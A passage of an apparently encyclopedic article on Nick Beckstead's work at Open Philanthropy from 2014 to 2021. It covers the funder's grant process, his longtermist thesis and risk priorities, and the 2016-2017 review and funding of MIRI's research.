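# Nick Beckstead's grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, 2014 to 2021

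## Beckstead's post at Open Philanthropy and the people he worked with

Nick Beckstead (born 1985) is an American philosopher who worked for the funder Open Philanthropy from late 2014 until November 2021. He started as a researcher comparing possible disasters, built the organisation's programmes in scientific research and effective altruism, and by the end oversaw much of its work on global catastrophic risks, which are risks bad enough to worsen the long-term course of civilisation, whether or not they cause extinction. Open Philanthropy prioritised two, advanced artificial intelligence and pandemics. In *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (Wiblin, 2017), an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Beckstead said he thought Open Philanthropy was the largest philanthropic foundation funding work on either. Because there were so few other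 funders, the opinions of a handful of staff strongly influenced which researchers and organisations could grow.

Beckstead belonged almost from the start to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. In his doctoral thesis, he defended a version of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

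### How the funder grew out of GiveWell

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched GiveWell in 2007 to recommend charities with strong evidence behind them. In 2011 GiveWell added a research arm, GiveWell Labs, to consider any kind of giving. The Labs' partners were Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz of the foundation Good Ventures. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana (GiveWell, 2017). Unlike GiveWell, which advised donors of every size, the Labs worked for a few very rich ones. In *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, Karnofsky (2017) writes that the Labs' staff dropped the emphasis on proven programmes and looked for causes that were important, neglected and tractable, accepting that many of the judgement calls would be debatable.

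The partners adopted the name Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014. Karnofsky (2014) explained in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)* that it was then only a name, a logo and a website, and that the staff formally belonged to GiveWell or Good Ventures. Beckstead joined a few months later. The project became an independent limited liability company on 1 June 2017. Its founders chose that form over a private foundation because it left staff free to recommend investments and other payments outside ordinary charity. Tuna, Moskovitz, Karnofsky, Hassenfeld and Alexander Berger made up the first board of managers. The organisation has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025.

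Open Philanthropy had a small staff for the money involved, with a headcount that Beckstead put "in the 20s" in 2017. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* reported more than $200 million in recommended grants for 2019, and his *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* reported more than $200 million again for 2020. Those totals covered GiveWell's top charities, criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and scientific research as well as catastrophic risks, so Beckstead's part of the budget was well short of the whole.

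The word "recommended", which appears throughout Open Philanthropy's pages, is a legal technicality. From mid-2015 most of the money was held in a donor-advised fund, a charitable account from which a sponsoring charity makes grants on the advice of the donor or the donor's adviser. Open Philanthropy gave the advice and the sponsor made the payment. Open Philanthropy later counted more than 3,500 formal recommendations since its beginning, over 99.5% of which led to a grant, so in practice it made the decision.

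### From a first conversation to a grant page

A program officer finds grants in a particular field and argues for them inside the organisation. Helen Toner, who managed the grantmaking process early in Beckstead's time, described how it worked then in *Our Grantmaking So Far*. Many opportunities came by word of mouth, and in other cases the officer made the first approach. Open Philanthropy rarely asked for a formal application. An investigation generally began with a call or meeting of about an hour, and still did years later.

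The staff member who takes on the case, usually a program officer, is called the grant investigator. The investigator first tries to find out roughly what is special about the project, how much money it needs, what it could do with more or less, who else might fund it, and what could go wrong. Before going deeper, the investigator needs permission from senior staff to express "strong interest". This early check is meant to stop grantees from spending weeks on a proposal that nobody at the funder wants. The investigator and the grantee then settle the details, and the investigator writes up the case for the grant and seeks final approval. Open Philanthropy later estimated that a typical investigation lasts one to three months and takes two to ten hours of the grantee's time.

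After a grant was paid, the investigator checked on progress, commonly every six months, and Open Philanthropy published a page about the grant. Most funders ask applicants to describe their own projects, but Open Philanthropy wrote the descriptions itself and included its reasons and doubts. From 2017, it no longer did this at length for every grant.

These pages are the main public record of Beckstead's work, and they need careful reading. For example, Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism* (2017) describes a grant of about $2.5 million to a central organisation in the movement. The grant was general support, which a recipient may spend on any of its work. The page lists Beckstead as grant investigator but notes that he reviewed the page and did not write it, so a colleague may have worded the reasons. The Centre for Effective Altruism's own announcement, *Announcing grant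 from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), adds that Beckstead was also one of its trustees.

In *Projects, People and Processes*, Karnofsky (2017) distinguished three ways for a donor to delegate. The donor can judge each project personally and leave staff only the search, set up criteria and scoring panels as government research agencies do, or pick trusted people and defer to them. Karnofsky favoured trusting people, because a program officer who must persuade a less informed superior will tend to propose grants that are easy to justify, and may hold back the ones that look best to someone who knows the details. He granted that judging people is hard and that a trusted person may favour friends.

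Open Philanthropy compromised with what it called the 50/40/10 rule. Karnofsky and Tuna, who signed off on grants in 2017, wanted to understand and feel excited about at least half of each officer's portfolio. For another 40%, they only had to be able to imagine agreeing if they knew more. They would defer entirely to the officer on the last 10%, provided the possible harm was manageable. A grant under Beckstead's name is therefore good evidence of what he recommended, but weaker evidence of what his superiors thought of it.

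### From Rutgers to Open Philanthropy

Beckstead studied mathematics and philosophy at the University of Minnesota and earned his doctorate in philosophy at Rutgers. He had read the ethicist Peter Singer as an undergraduate and felt, he told Wiblin, some "vague utilitarian guilt". In 2006 he considered philosophy, economics, and earning a lot of money. He chose philosophy because he seemed most likely to be exceptional at it, and at first worked on epistemology, hoping to find better general standards of reasoning.

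He turned away from that path because he came to doubt that academic epistemology was making much practical progress, and because reading a biography of Paul Farmer, the doctor who founded the health charity Partners in Health, left him unexcited about his own future. Around 2009 he took a class with Singer, who introduced him to GiveWell, and a colleague pointed him to the work of Nick Bostrom, a philosopher of extreme risks. He co-founded the first American chapter of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. According to a biography on the EA Forum, he pledged half of his post-tax income until retirement.

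Beckstead spent one summer of his doctorate at GiveWell and another at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, which then hired him as a research fellow. He and Open Philanthropy already knew each other well when it offered him a job, after he had spent almost two years at Oxford. Open Philanthropy's staff had previously commissioned him to study disaster shelters as a way of helping civilisation recover from a catastrophe (Coefficient Giving, *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*). In October 2014 he was working on contract and was due to start full-time in December (Karnofsky 2014, *Update on Open Philanthropy Project*).

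### How the job changed

Beckstead's first task was to carry out shallow investigations, short surveys meant to show whether a risk deserved a closer look. Howie Lempel led the catastrophic-risk work and was studying biosecurity and geoengineering, then the leading candidates. Risks from AI were still among the topics studied in less depth.

When Wiblin interviewed him in September 2017, Beckstead said that he had recommended almost all his grants in the previous year and a half, and that it was mostly too early to know how they had gone. By then he spent most of his time on biology grants and the effective altruism community, including the part of it concerned with existential risk, the danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. He also occasionally helped with strategy, including the philosophical question of how to divide money among causes. Wiblin was a friendly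 interviewer, and said that Beckstead was his boss "in a sense", since the Centre for Effective Altruism was the umbrella organisation for 80,000 Hours. But Beckstead's account of his work is specific, and Open Philanthropy's own plans from those years are compatible with it.

With the shift, he lost the chance to take a single research project from start to finish, which he had found satisfying in his earlier job. He also noticed that funders played a fairly limited part in the histories he read of great achievements in science, commerce and politics, and he called this perhaps his biggest uncertainty about whether he was doing the best thing.

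By 2020 he oversaw a substantial part of Open Philanthropy's research and grantmaking on catastrophic risks. Someone in that role is also responsible for grants that other people investigate, so counting the grant pages that name him probably understates his influence in the later years.

### The science grants

The science programme's largest funding commitments up to 2017 were to Target Malaria, Impossible Foods and Ed Boyden's laboratory at MIT. Target Malaria is developing gene drives, genetic changes that spread through a wild population, to eliminate malaria by modifying the mosquitoes that carry it. Impossible Foods makes plant-based substitutes for meat. Boyden's group was working on expansion microscopy and other techniques for imaging the brain.

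Beckstead was not a biologist, and scientists did much of the programme's work. Open Philanthropy announced that Chris Somerville, a professor who had taught at Berkeley and Stanford, would lead much of the research work as a scientific adviser. The advisers assessed the technical material, while Beckstead handled questions a scientist might not think to ask: how much good success would do, how neglected the field was, and how soon and how probably the technology would arrive. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* reports that the programme accounted for over $30 million in recommendations in 2017.

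The investigation of meat grown from animal cells is an example of this arrangement. Beckstead and a scientific consultant talked to several of the main people in the field, looked at comparable industries such as tissue engineering, and tried to estimate the lowest price the product could reach. He estimated that this took perhaps a couple of hundred hours. They could not see how costs would fall far enough, and scientists with no stake in the matter were very sceptical. Somerville later reviewed the cost analysis too. Some effective altruists objected that the potential benefit was large enough to justify a long shot. Beckstead replied that a funder willing to back long shots should ask which ones are best, and that poor early signs count against a candidate. He added that it gave him pause that people he respected were unconvinced, and that he was unsure Open Philanthropy had made the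 right decision.

### Who held the neighbouring jobs

Karnofsky ranked above Beckstead in the grant approval process and also worked on AI risk. Lempel had left by autumn 2017. By then Jaime Yassif, a former adviser at the US Department of Defense, had taken over biosecurity, which is one reason to be careful about crediting Beckstead with grants in that field. Beckstead's biology work overlapped with hers on the scientific side, and he told Wiblin that the policy side was less his area.

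Claire Zabel worked most closely with Beckstead. She joined in August 2015 as a research analyst and was helping with the biology grants in 2017. She later led the grantmaking on effective altruism, according to her profile on The Org, a third-party staff directory. Much of that programme's money went to field-building, which means increasing the number and skill of people working on a problem.

Open Philanthropy had a committee, rather than a single officer, decide grants to the largest recipients in the effective altruism community. *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, last updated in September 2019, describes a small group of staff and outside advisers who read the recipients' materials, met to discuss them, and then each divided a fixed budget among the organisations. Members could also vote to save part of the budget for later. Each organisation's grant was the average of the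 votes, so one enthusiastic member could raise it but not set it alone. If three members proposed $1 million, $1 million and $4 million, the organisation would get $2 million, whereas a majority vote would have given it $1 million.

Open Philanthropy said it wanted the committee because its staff had struggled to decide how large these grants should be, and did not think they understood each organisation well enough to hold it to account, given how much of its funding they supplied. They also suspected that individual donors overestimated how deep Open Philanthropy's investigations went. The committee ran until February 2022, after Beckstead had left. Its page does not name the members, so readers cannot tell from it whether or how he voted, and the amounts the committee set cannot be treated as his personal judgements.

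### Was he head of AI safety?

Daniel Dewey led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, the research into making AI systems do what their designers intend. Some secondary accounts call Beckstead the organisation's head of AI safety, but its plans for 2016 and 2017 count against this. *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* has Dewey working on AI risk full-time, with Beckstead and Karnofsky each giving it "significant time". *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* again assigns all of Dewey's time to AI, but only part of Beckstead's, Toner's and Karnofsky's. When Open Philanthropy gave Dewey a grant in 2022, it described him as its former program officer for AI risk. Catherine Olsson, who had been an engineer at Google Brain and OpenAI, joined the AI work in January 2019 (Levine 2019, *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research*).

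The label "head of AI safety" is closer to accurate for the end of this period. Dewey was already receiving Open Philanthropy's money as a grantee in May 2021, so he had presumably left the staff by then. That October, the organisation invited researchers to propose alignment projects on deep learning systems, for up to $1 million each over two years. *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (abergal, 2021) lists Beckstead as a co-author of all five parts. He and Asya Bergal also wrote the section on why advanced AI might be dangerous, and Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* includes a warning that their views might not represent those of the organisation as a whole. This was direct work on technical safety, though his remit as a senior manager covered catastrophic risks more broadly. Open Philanthropy did not use the title "head of AI safety" for him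 on any of these pages.

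## How he decided which risks to fund

In his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), Beckstead argued that what matters most, from a global perspective, is doing what is best in expectation for the path along which our descendants develop over millions, billions and trillions of years. He brought the thesis's way of comparing disasters to Open Philanthropy. He wrote that he did not have great confidence in his claim about the far future, but thought it could well be true and that most thoughtful people gave it too little credence. He also limited the claim to good and bad consequences, leaving aside justice, special obligations and how much the present generation must sacrifice.

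### The argument of the thesis

Beckstead started from the premise that humanity's future may be vast, counting any valuable successors to our species as part of humanity. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. He thought it overconfident to put humanity's chance of lasting that long below 1% or above 99%, so he assumed 1%. If it did, he gave it at least another 1% chance of settling other star systems and surviving for 100 trillion years, while the longest-lived stars still burn. Multiplying 1% by 1% by 100 trillion years gives 10 billion expected years of civilisation.

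He then argued that the value of all this time roughly adds up. He divided history into long periods, such as centuries, and made four assumptions about them:

- A century in which people live good lives is better than an empty one.
- How much a century adds to the value of history does not depend on what happens in other centuries.
- Nor does it depend on when the century occurs.
- An uncertain prospect is worth its expected value, which is the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together.

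The argument depends most on the second assumption, which Beckstead defended with a thought experiment. World leaders decide to build an asteroid defence, mainly for the sake of future generations, and then learn that a huge and happy civilisation once flourished in an unreachable part of the universe. It would be odd for them to conclude that the defence now matters less, but that conclusion can follow if additional lives lose value once there have been enough of them.

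The remaining premise is that present action can change the course of the future. Beckstead pointed out that people had already tracked most large asteroids near the Earth, set up disease surveillance and cut nuclear stockpiles, and he thought that further work could reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by one in a million. On his figures, that reduction is worth 10,000 expected years, or 100 centuries, while making the present century go twice as well would add the value of one century.

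This hundredfold advantage depends on space settlement. Without it, a 1% chance of a billion years gives 10 million expected years, and a one-in-a-million reduction in risk is worth ten years, a tenth of what doubling the value of this century would add. Belfield (2021), in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, argued that the case works even if humanity never leaves Earth, because trillions of people could still live here. Extinction would then still be a colossal loss, but with Beckstead's cautious odds, only a larger reduction in risk would beat a great improvement in the present. The yearly risk of extinction must also fall very low at some point, because a constant risk of one in a million would give an expected future of only a million years. Beckstead expected the risk to fall once people lived in many places, since a single disaster could no longer kill everyone.

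Beckstead thought reducing existential risk was not all that mattered. In reply to Bostrom's proposal that altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, he argued that smaller lasting changes, for instance in values or political institutions, might be easier to bring about and could improve the whole future by a small fraction. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill cited him as a forerunner and set out to make the argument for longtermism more rigorous and derive it from a wider range of moral views.

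### Three objections and his replies

In 2017 Beckstead discussed the main objections with Wiblin. One comes from person-affecting views, which give little or no weight to the happiness of people who will exist only if we act in a certain way. Supporters of these views argue that if a future utopia never comes about, nobody will exist to complain about missing it. Their slogan is that we should make people happy, not make happy people.

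Beckstead replied that if we prevent a future full of miserable lives, nobody will exist to be grateful for that either, yet few people would call preventing it worthless. Someone who disagrees can answer that creating miserable lives is bad while creating happy ones is neutral. But almost any long future will contain some miserable lives, so if only those count, saving the world is bad as far as future people are concerned, which Beckstead thought could not be right.

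That is a strong reply to strict versions of the view but a weaker one to moderate versions, which only give possible people less weight. If risk reduction starts with Beckstead's hundredfold advantage, giving possible people a tenth of the normal weight still leaves it ten times better, but a weight below a hundredth reverses the result. He also acknowledged he had not covered every version, and recommended a paper by the philosopher Chris Meacham as an underrated attempt to rescue the view.

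Another objection is that later benefits count for less. In his thesis, Beckstead used the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of someone who leaves broken glass in a wood. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a child's injury from the glass ten years from now counts over a hundred times as much as the same injury a century later. Beckstead accepted discounting as a rough tool for comparing investments over decades, but told Wiblin that it goes "a little bit crazy" when a billion years of utopia in the distant future is worth less than a penny. Some economists argue that governments should discount because their citizens do. Beckstead answered that he was asking what people ought to want. That answer defends the moral claim but leaves open what a democratic government should do when voters disagree with it.

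The third objection is that nobody can predict the far future well enough to improve it. In the talk *The Case for Longtermism*, Greaves called the difficulty of affecting the far future the most serious objection to longtermism. Beckstead found it implausible that nothing could be done about any of the risks. If thousands of people worked on pandemics, he said, they could surely help the world detect an outbreak earlier and produce a vaccine faster.

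This shows that people can reduce some risks, but not by how much, and his "one in a million" is a guess. It also doesn't settle whether working on particular risks is the best use of effort. Beckstead acknowledged that improving the institutions of powerful countries might matter more, and said the answer depended on differences of degree.

### The passage on rich and poor countries

One paragraph of the thesis later drew more attention than the rest. In it, Beckstead considered what follows if good works matter mostly through their "ripple effects", the indirect consequences that spread through the people they help. He now ranked preventing suffering on factory farms lower than before, because he thought it did little to shape the far future. He then compared saving a life in a rich country with saving one in a poor country. By ordinary humanitarian standards, he wrote, the two are about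 equally important. But rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more, so saving a life there might have larger ripple effects. It now seemed more plausible to him that saving a life in a rich country was "substantially more important", other things being equal.

The philosopher Émile Torres, a prominent critic of longtermism, quoted three sentences of this passage in the magazine *Current Affairs*, and some of the argument that followed was about racism. Defenders called the quotation selective and stressed the words "other things being equal". They argued that saving a life in a rich country costs vastly more, so the passage gives a donor little reason to stop funding health in poor ones. Others replied that someone arguing towards such a troubling conclusion should take more care, or that inequality itself has harmful ripple effects because it causes instability. In *A Harmful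 Idea*, Torres dismissed a defence of longtermism by Avital Balwit, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, as wrong about almost everything, and noted that she was defending the views of her boss, Bostrom.

The point about cost is a good answer to anyone who reads the passage as advice on where to give. But Beckstead still put forward the ranking, though tentatively and on thin evidence. Elsewhere in the thesis he acknowledged that faster development could either raise or lower existential risk, so larger ripple effects are not necessarily better.

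### Disasters short of extinction

Beckstead gave his clearest statement of how this philosophy applied to Open Philanthropy's work in *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks*, an August 2015 GiveWell blog post. He divided disasters into level 1 events, which kill hundreds of millions of people, as an extreme pandemic might, and level 2 events, which kill everyone.

He associated an almost exclusive focus on level 2 with the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches the dangers of advanced AI. On this view, the long-term future matters overwhelmingly, but only extinction does lasting damage because humanity would eventually recover from anything less. Beckstead agreed about the importance of the long-term future but disputed that humanity would always recover, and he favoured a "dual focus" on both levels.

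Beckstead compared the two levels by multiplying how likely an event was by its chance of doing permanent damage. For almost every risk, he thought a level 1 event much more likely than a level 2 event, and he saw some chance that civilisation would never fully recover from a level 1 event. As an invented example, suppose level 1 events are a hundred times as likely, and one in a hundred does permanent damage on the scale of extinction. The two levels would then threaten the long-term future equally. Beckstead estimated only that the two threats were roughly comparable.

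The chance of permanent damage is the hardest part to estimate, and Beckstead approached it through history. The scientific and social progress of the last few centuries is unprecedented, and scholars disagree about what caused it. He consulted the historian David Christian, who thought some very general features of industrialisation were bound to appear eventually, and the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who thought industrialisation had required an unusual scientific culture in Europe. If Mokyr is right, a disaster that destroyed that culture might end the progress permanently.

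Past disasters offer little reassurance that humanity would recover from a future catastrophe. By the estimates Beckstead cited, the two world wars and the 1918 influenza each killed 5% or less of the world's population. The Black Death killed between 17% and 45%, but it came before the rapid progress began. Beckstead compared humanity to someone tending a sapling without knowing how saplings work. That person could not be confident that the sapling would still become a great redwood after losing 40% of its branches.

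He also described how the damage might happen. During a long stall in science, civilisation could suffer another catastrophe or use up its fossil fuels before it found replacements. An authoritarian government might take power and use advanced technology to keep it. Less careful people might then develop AI in a more violent world. He also considered that a disaster might help, by serving as a warning or giving institutions more time to mature before dangerous technologies arrived. He judged that the harms outweighed these benefits, but admitted that he had not fully explained why.

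AI was the possible exception, because it might be about as likely to cause extinction as a lesser catastrophe. Beckstead quoted Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, who had argued that people in bunkers could survive a nuclear war or a pandemic, but that a hostile superintelligence could seek them out. Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the post, added that if AI replaced humanity, technological civilisation might continue, and the long-term loss would depend on how much less valuable that civilisation was.

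Shulman also objected that institutions give extinction little extra attention, so there might be neglected opportunities to prevent it even if the two levels pose similar total danger. Beckstead went through the candidates and found the two levels about equally neglected in most cases. Shulman called these good points.

The disagreement affected which work was worth funding. Beckstead thought natural pandemics were extremely unlikely to kill everyone, so a funder who cares only about extinction would have little reason to prepare for them. With a dual focus, the same preparations can be worth funding. He wrote that he and his colleagues might substantially change their approach if they changed their minds.

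### Why AI and pandemics came first

Beckstead chose among the risks by asking how likely each was to derail civilisation, how much money and talent already went into reducing it, and how much anyone could do about it. Open Philanthropy applied these tests of importance, neglectedness and tractability to all its causes. It published a spreadsheet ranking the risks in 2015, and two years later Beckstead told Wiblin that he still mostly agreed with the ranking.

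Some familiar risks did poorly on these tests. In his thesis, he estimated the chance of a ten-kilometre asteroid hitting Earth in a given century at about one in a million, and astronomers had already found the vast majority of large asteroids near Earth. In his reply to Shulman, he wrote that a geomagnetic storm had essentially no chance of causing extinction, and that governments and philanthropists already gave substantial attention to US-Russia nuclear relations.

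AI and engineered pandemics scored among the highest for the likelihood of derailing civilisation, and philanthropists spent very little on reducing these risks. They scored lower on tractability, and Beckstead said it was harder to tell whether work on them was succeeding than it was with malaria or asteroid detection. He thought preparation was worthwhile if there was some chance that transformative AI, or the ability to engineer devastating pandemics, would arrive within a couple of decades. In 2017 he considered very powerful AI that soon an important possibility, though not his main guess.

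Beckstead divided the danger from AI into two kinds. People might lose control of a powerful system because its goals differ from what its designers intended, or the system might do exactly what its users want and give one group a dangerous amount of power. Each danger can make the other worse. If the system is hard to control and rival groups fear one another's success, they may take risks to build it first. Beckstead thought the effective altruism community had mostly discussed the technical problem of control. He wanted more people to work on a plan for handling powerful AI that the main companies and states could all accept, and said Open Philanthropy was struggling to find them.

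### From broad to targeted work

Beckstead distinguished targeted interventions, which address a particular danger such as an engineered pandemic, from broad ones, such as better education or forecasting, which could help in many futures. He favoured neither in his thesis, but by 2017 he had moved towards targeted work.

Beckstead gave Wiblin two main reasons for funding work on specific risks rather than broad improvements. Broad improvements are popular and so less neglected, since every company that wants to grow is already promoting economic growth. He had also become more confident in the arguments about AI. He had once been waiting for a "secret argument", known to better-informed people, that AI was less important than it seemed, but he had largely not heard one. That is some evidence that AI is important, but its strength depends on how hard well-informed sceptics had tried to persuade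 him otherwise. He conceded that someone who expects the future to consist mainly of surprises should still prefer broad work.

Broad interventions, such as speeding up economic growth, are difficult to judge. Some risks build up every year, such as the danger of war while large nuclear arsenals exist, and faster progress could shorten the time spent exposed to them. Other risks arrive with a new technology, and faster progress leaves less time to prepare. Beckstead guessed that faster growth was better on balance, partly because prosperous societies tend to be more peaceful, but he thought reasonable people could disagree. He still favoured some broad work, such as better forecasting, and placed the growth of effective altruism somewhere between broad and targeted work.

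### Tiny probabilities and enormous values

Multiplying small chances by enormous stakes leads to a problem that Beckstead raised in his thesis and returned to at Open Philanthropy. He and the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas described it in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2021), a working paper later published in *Noûs*. Beckstead wrote the first draft from a thesis chapter, and Thomas contributed most of the revisions and new ideas.

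Beckstead and Thomas (2023) begin the published version with a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is worth ten times as many years but is only 0.1% less likely to work, and he keeps repeating the offer. After *n* trades, the ticket is worth 10ⁿ years and works with probability 0.999ⁿ.

| Trades accepted | Years of happy life on the ticket | Chance that it works |
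|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 1 followed by 693 zeros | about 50% |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | less than 1 in a billion trillion |

Each trade looks favorable, since it multiplies the expected number of years of life by 9.99. But someone who accepts all 50,000 trades gives up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

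Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value such gambles has one of three unwelcome results. A timid theory sometimes rules out a trade, however large the gain and however slight the added risk. If it does so because it puts an upper limit on value, then helping people out of extreme poverty could be worth almost nothing because wonderful things once happened in a remote galaxy. Under a reckless theory, it is better to give up any certain good for a chance of a large enough gain, however tiny that chance is. Followers of such a theory are likely to become obsessed with infinite rewards, and might spend a civilisation's resources on hopeless research into them instead of building a utopia. The last option is to accept that the third ticket could be better than the second, and the second better than the first, without the third being better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas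 were not inclined to accept this, and called all the options deeply unpalatable.

The difficulty is central to the thesis, in which Beckstead added up value without limit and weighted it by probability, a reckless method. He had no solution in 2013 and proposed to keep using inconsistent principles, but "tastefully". Other philosophers have since questioned whether the timid alternative is any safer. Tarsney argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023) that nobody can fully and consistently satisfy the intuitions against long shots.

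### The case without longtermism

A funder can avoid much of this trouble if the risks are large enough to worry people who care only about the present. Shulman, the researcher who had commented on Beckstead's post, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the risks are that large. They object that basing policy on the longtermist argument would require governments to impose extreme sacrifices on living people for minuscule reductions in existential risk, which voters would not accept.

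Shulman and Thornley start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% risk of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade at a constant rate. They count a disaster as a global catastrophe if it kills at least five billion people, out of a population of fewer than nine billion. An average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. On these figures, ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on prevention.

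The figures are judgements, and those for AI are the most speculative. The assumption of a constant rate also matters, since Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that much of the danger may lie more than a decade away. But the argument would still hold with considerably lower estimates, and it supports work on both risks that Beckstead put first, even for people who don't accept his thesis.

Longtermism still matters for projects that do little for people alive today. Shulman and Thornley's main example is refuges to help civilisation recover after a catastrophe. Beckstead had studied such refuges before joining Open Philanthropy and concluded that further work on them had relatively limited potential.

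## How he judged, sized and renewed grants

After Open Philanthropy made AI a priority, it had to decide what to do about MIRI. MIRI had been writing about the danger of AI since the early 2000s, but few outsiders felt able to judge its research. Beckstead was the primary investigator for the first grant, in 2016, although his title was then program officer for scientific research. Open Philanthropy gave an unusually long explanation of this decision and attributed the opinions in it mainly to Beckstead, Dewey and Karnofsky.

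### The review of MIRI's research

MIRI's main programme, Agent Foundations, was mathematical work on how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. As Dewey understood the argument for it, people who do not know how an AI system should reason will make mistakes when they design one, and even small mistakes in a very powerful system could be catastrophic.

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, favouring work by newer staff, and received five. It wanted to know what one more researcher would add. Recent work was also less likely to include collaborations with Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. Four of the results concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. The fifth concerned how a computer system can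 reason reliably about systems like itself.

Two of the four technical advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read each of the first four papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student provided outside reviews. MIRI wanted to keep the fifth result confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it, after a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the programme would make AI safer, while Beckstead talked to MIRI about its management, staffing and budget. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

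Most reviewers found the work nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was the reviewer of a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, who thought that relatively few computer scientists could have done the work. Open Philanthropy compared the total reviewed output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. That comparison covers only the sample reviewed, and MIRI put out ten papers on its technical programmes between January 2015 and March 2016.

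The advisers also doubted that solving these problems was crucial to making AI safe. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, led to transformative AI within 20 years. The most capable AI systems built since then have come from deep learning, which supports their doubt.

### MIRI's complaint

MIRI (2016) acknowledged that the reviews were generally negative, but replied that two of the criticised papers had led directly to the more significant fifth result. Nate Soares, its executive director, called the reviews "a very valuable record" in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016). He later complained that the papers had probably been a poor choice for external review. MIRI had sent Beckstead the results it considered most important, some of which were easy to prove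 once someone had thought of them. Soares thought the achievement was noticing that two natural approaches to logical uncertainty conflicted, which a reviewer grading the difficulty of the proofs would miss. He had told Beckstead beforehand that he saw only an 8% chance of outside reviewers calling one of the papers good. MIRI had also submitted a paper better suited to academic readers, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet other criteria.

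Soares called this an honest miscommunication and took some of the blame. He had meant that the papers themselves showed little about MIRI's progress, while Open Philanthropy's staff seem to have thought he was discounting only the external reviews.

The complaint has some force. Negative reviews are weak evidence if the reviewers would probably have been unimpressed whether or not MIRI was making progress. But a group making no progress could make the same argument, and a donor needs some test that such a group could fail. Dewey's view counts for more than the anonymous reviews because he had worked with MIRI before and remained unconvinced after spending far longer on the question than any ordinary reviewer would.

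### Why Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 anyway

Open Philanthropy recommended the grant despite "strong reservations" about the research. It was unsure of its own assessment, partly because Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, was also the most optimistic. It expected MIRI to bring more people into the field and to keep some of them looking for ways standard approaches could fail. It also wanted to recognise MIRI's past work, which included in-depth writing as early as 2001 about value alignment, the problem of giving an AI system goals that match what people want. Finally, it thought MIRI's senior staff deserved some payment for the large amount of time they had spent on the review.

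Open Philanthropy also had reasons to give less. It believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid of being associated with it. If so, MIRI had driven some people away from the field while also helping it grow.

MIRI was spending about $2 million a year. A grant of $1.5 million a year for two years would have paid for four to six more researchers, and Open Philanthropy thought it could make a case for any annual amount from nothing up to that. It chose $500,000 as the amount that best signalled its attitude, roughly what it expected to give to strong academic researchers. Sizing a grant this way makes more sense for a funder whose decisions other donors watch than for one that only wants the most research per dollar, though such a signal is hard to control. With four days left in its 2016 fundraiser,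 MIRI had raised about $384,000. Soares estimated that this was perhaps 35% to 60% of what MIRI would have expected based on past fundraisers. He worried that donors might be leaving MIRI's funding to Open Philanthropy, or taking the grant as a hint to give less.

Open Philanthropy said there was a strong chance it would renew MIRI's grant after a year, and planned a deeper reassessment after two. To pass that reassessment, MIRI would probably need a stronger and more easily evaluated case for its research, impressive results from its newer machine learning programme, or some other new achievement.

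### How much one favourable review should count

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support early and with a much larger grant, recommending $3.75 million over three years. Beckstead was the investigator. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* attributes the change largely to a very positive review of the fifth result, by then a paper called "Logical Induction". The anonymous reviewer was a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and generally regarded in the field as outstanding.

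Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The probabilities work like prices in a betting market, set so that no trader using a strategy that can be computed reasonably quickly can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum.

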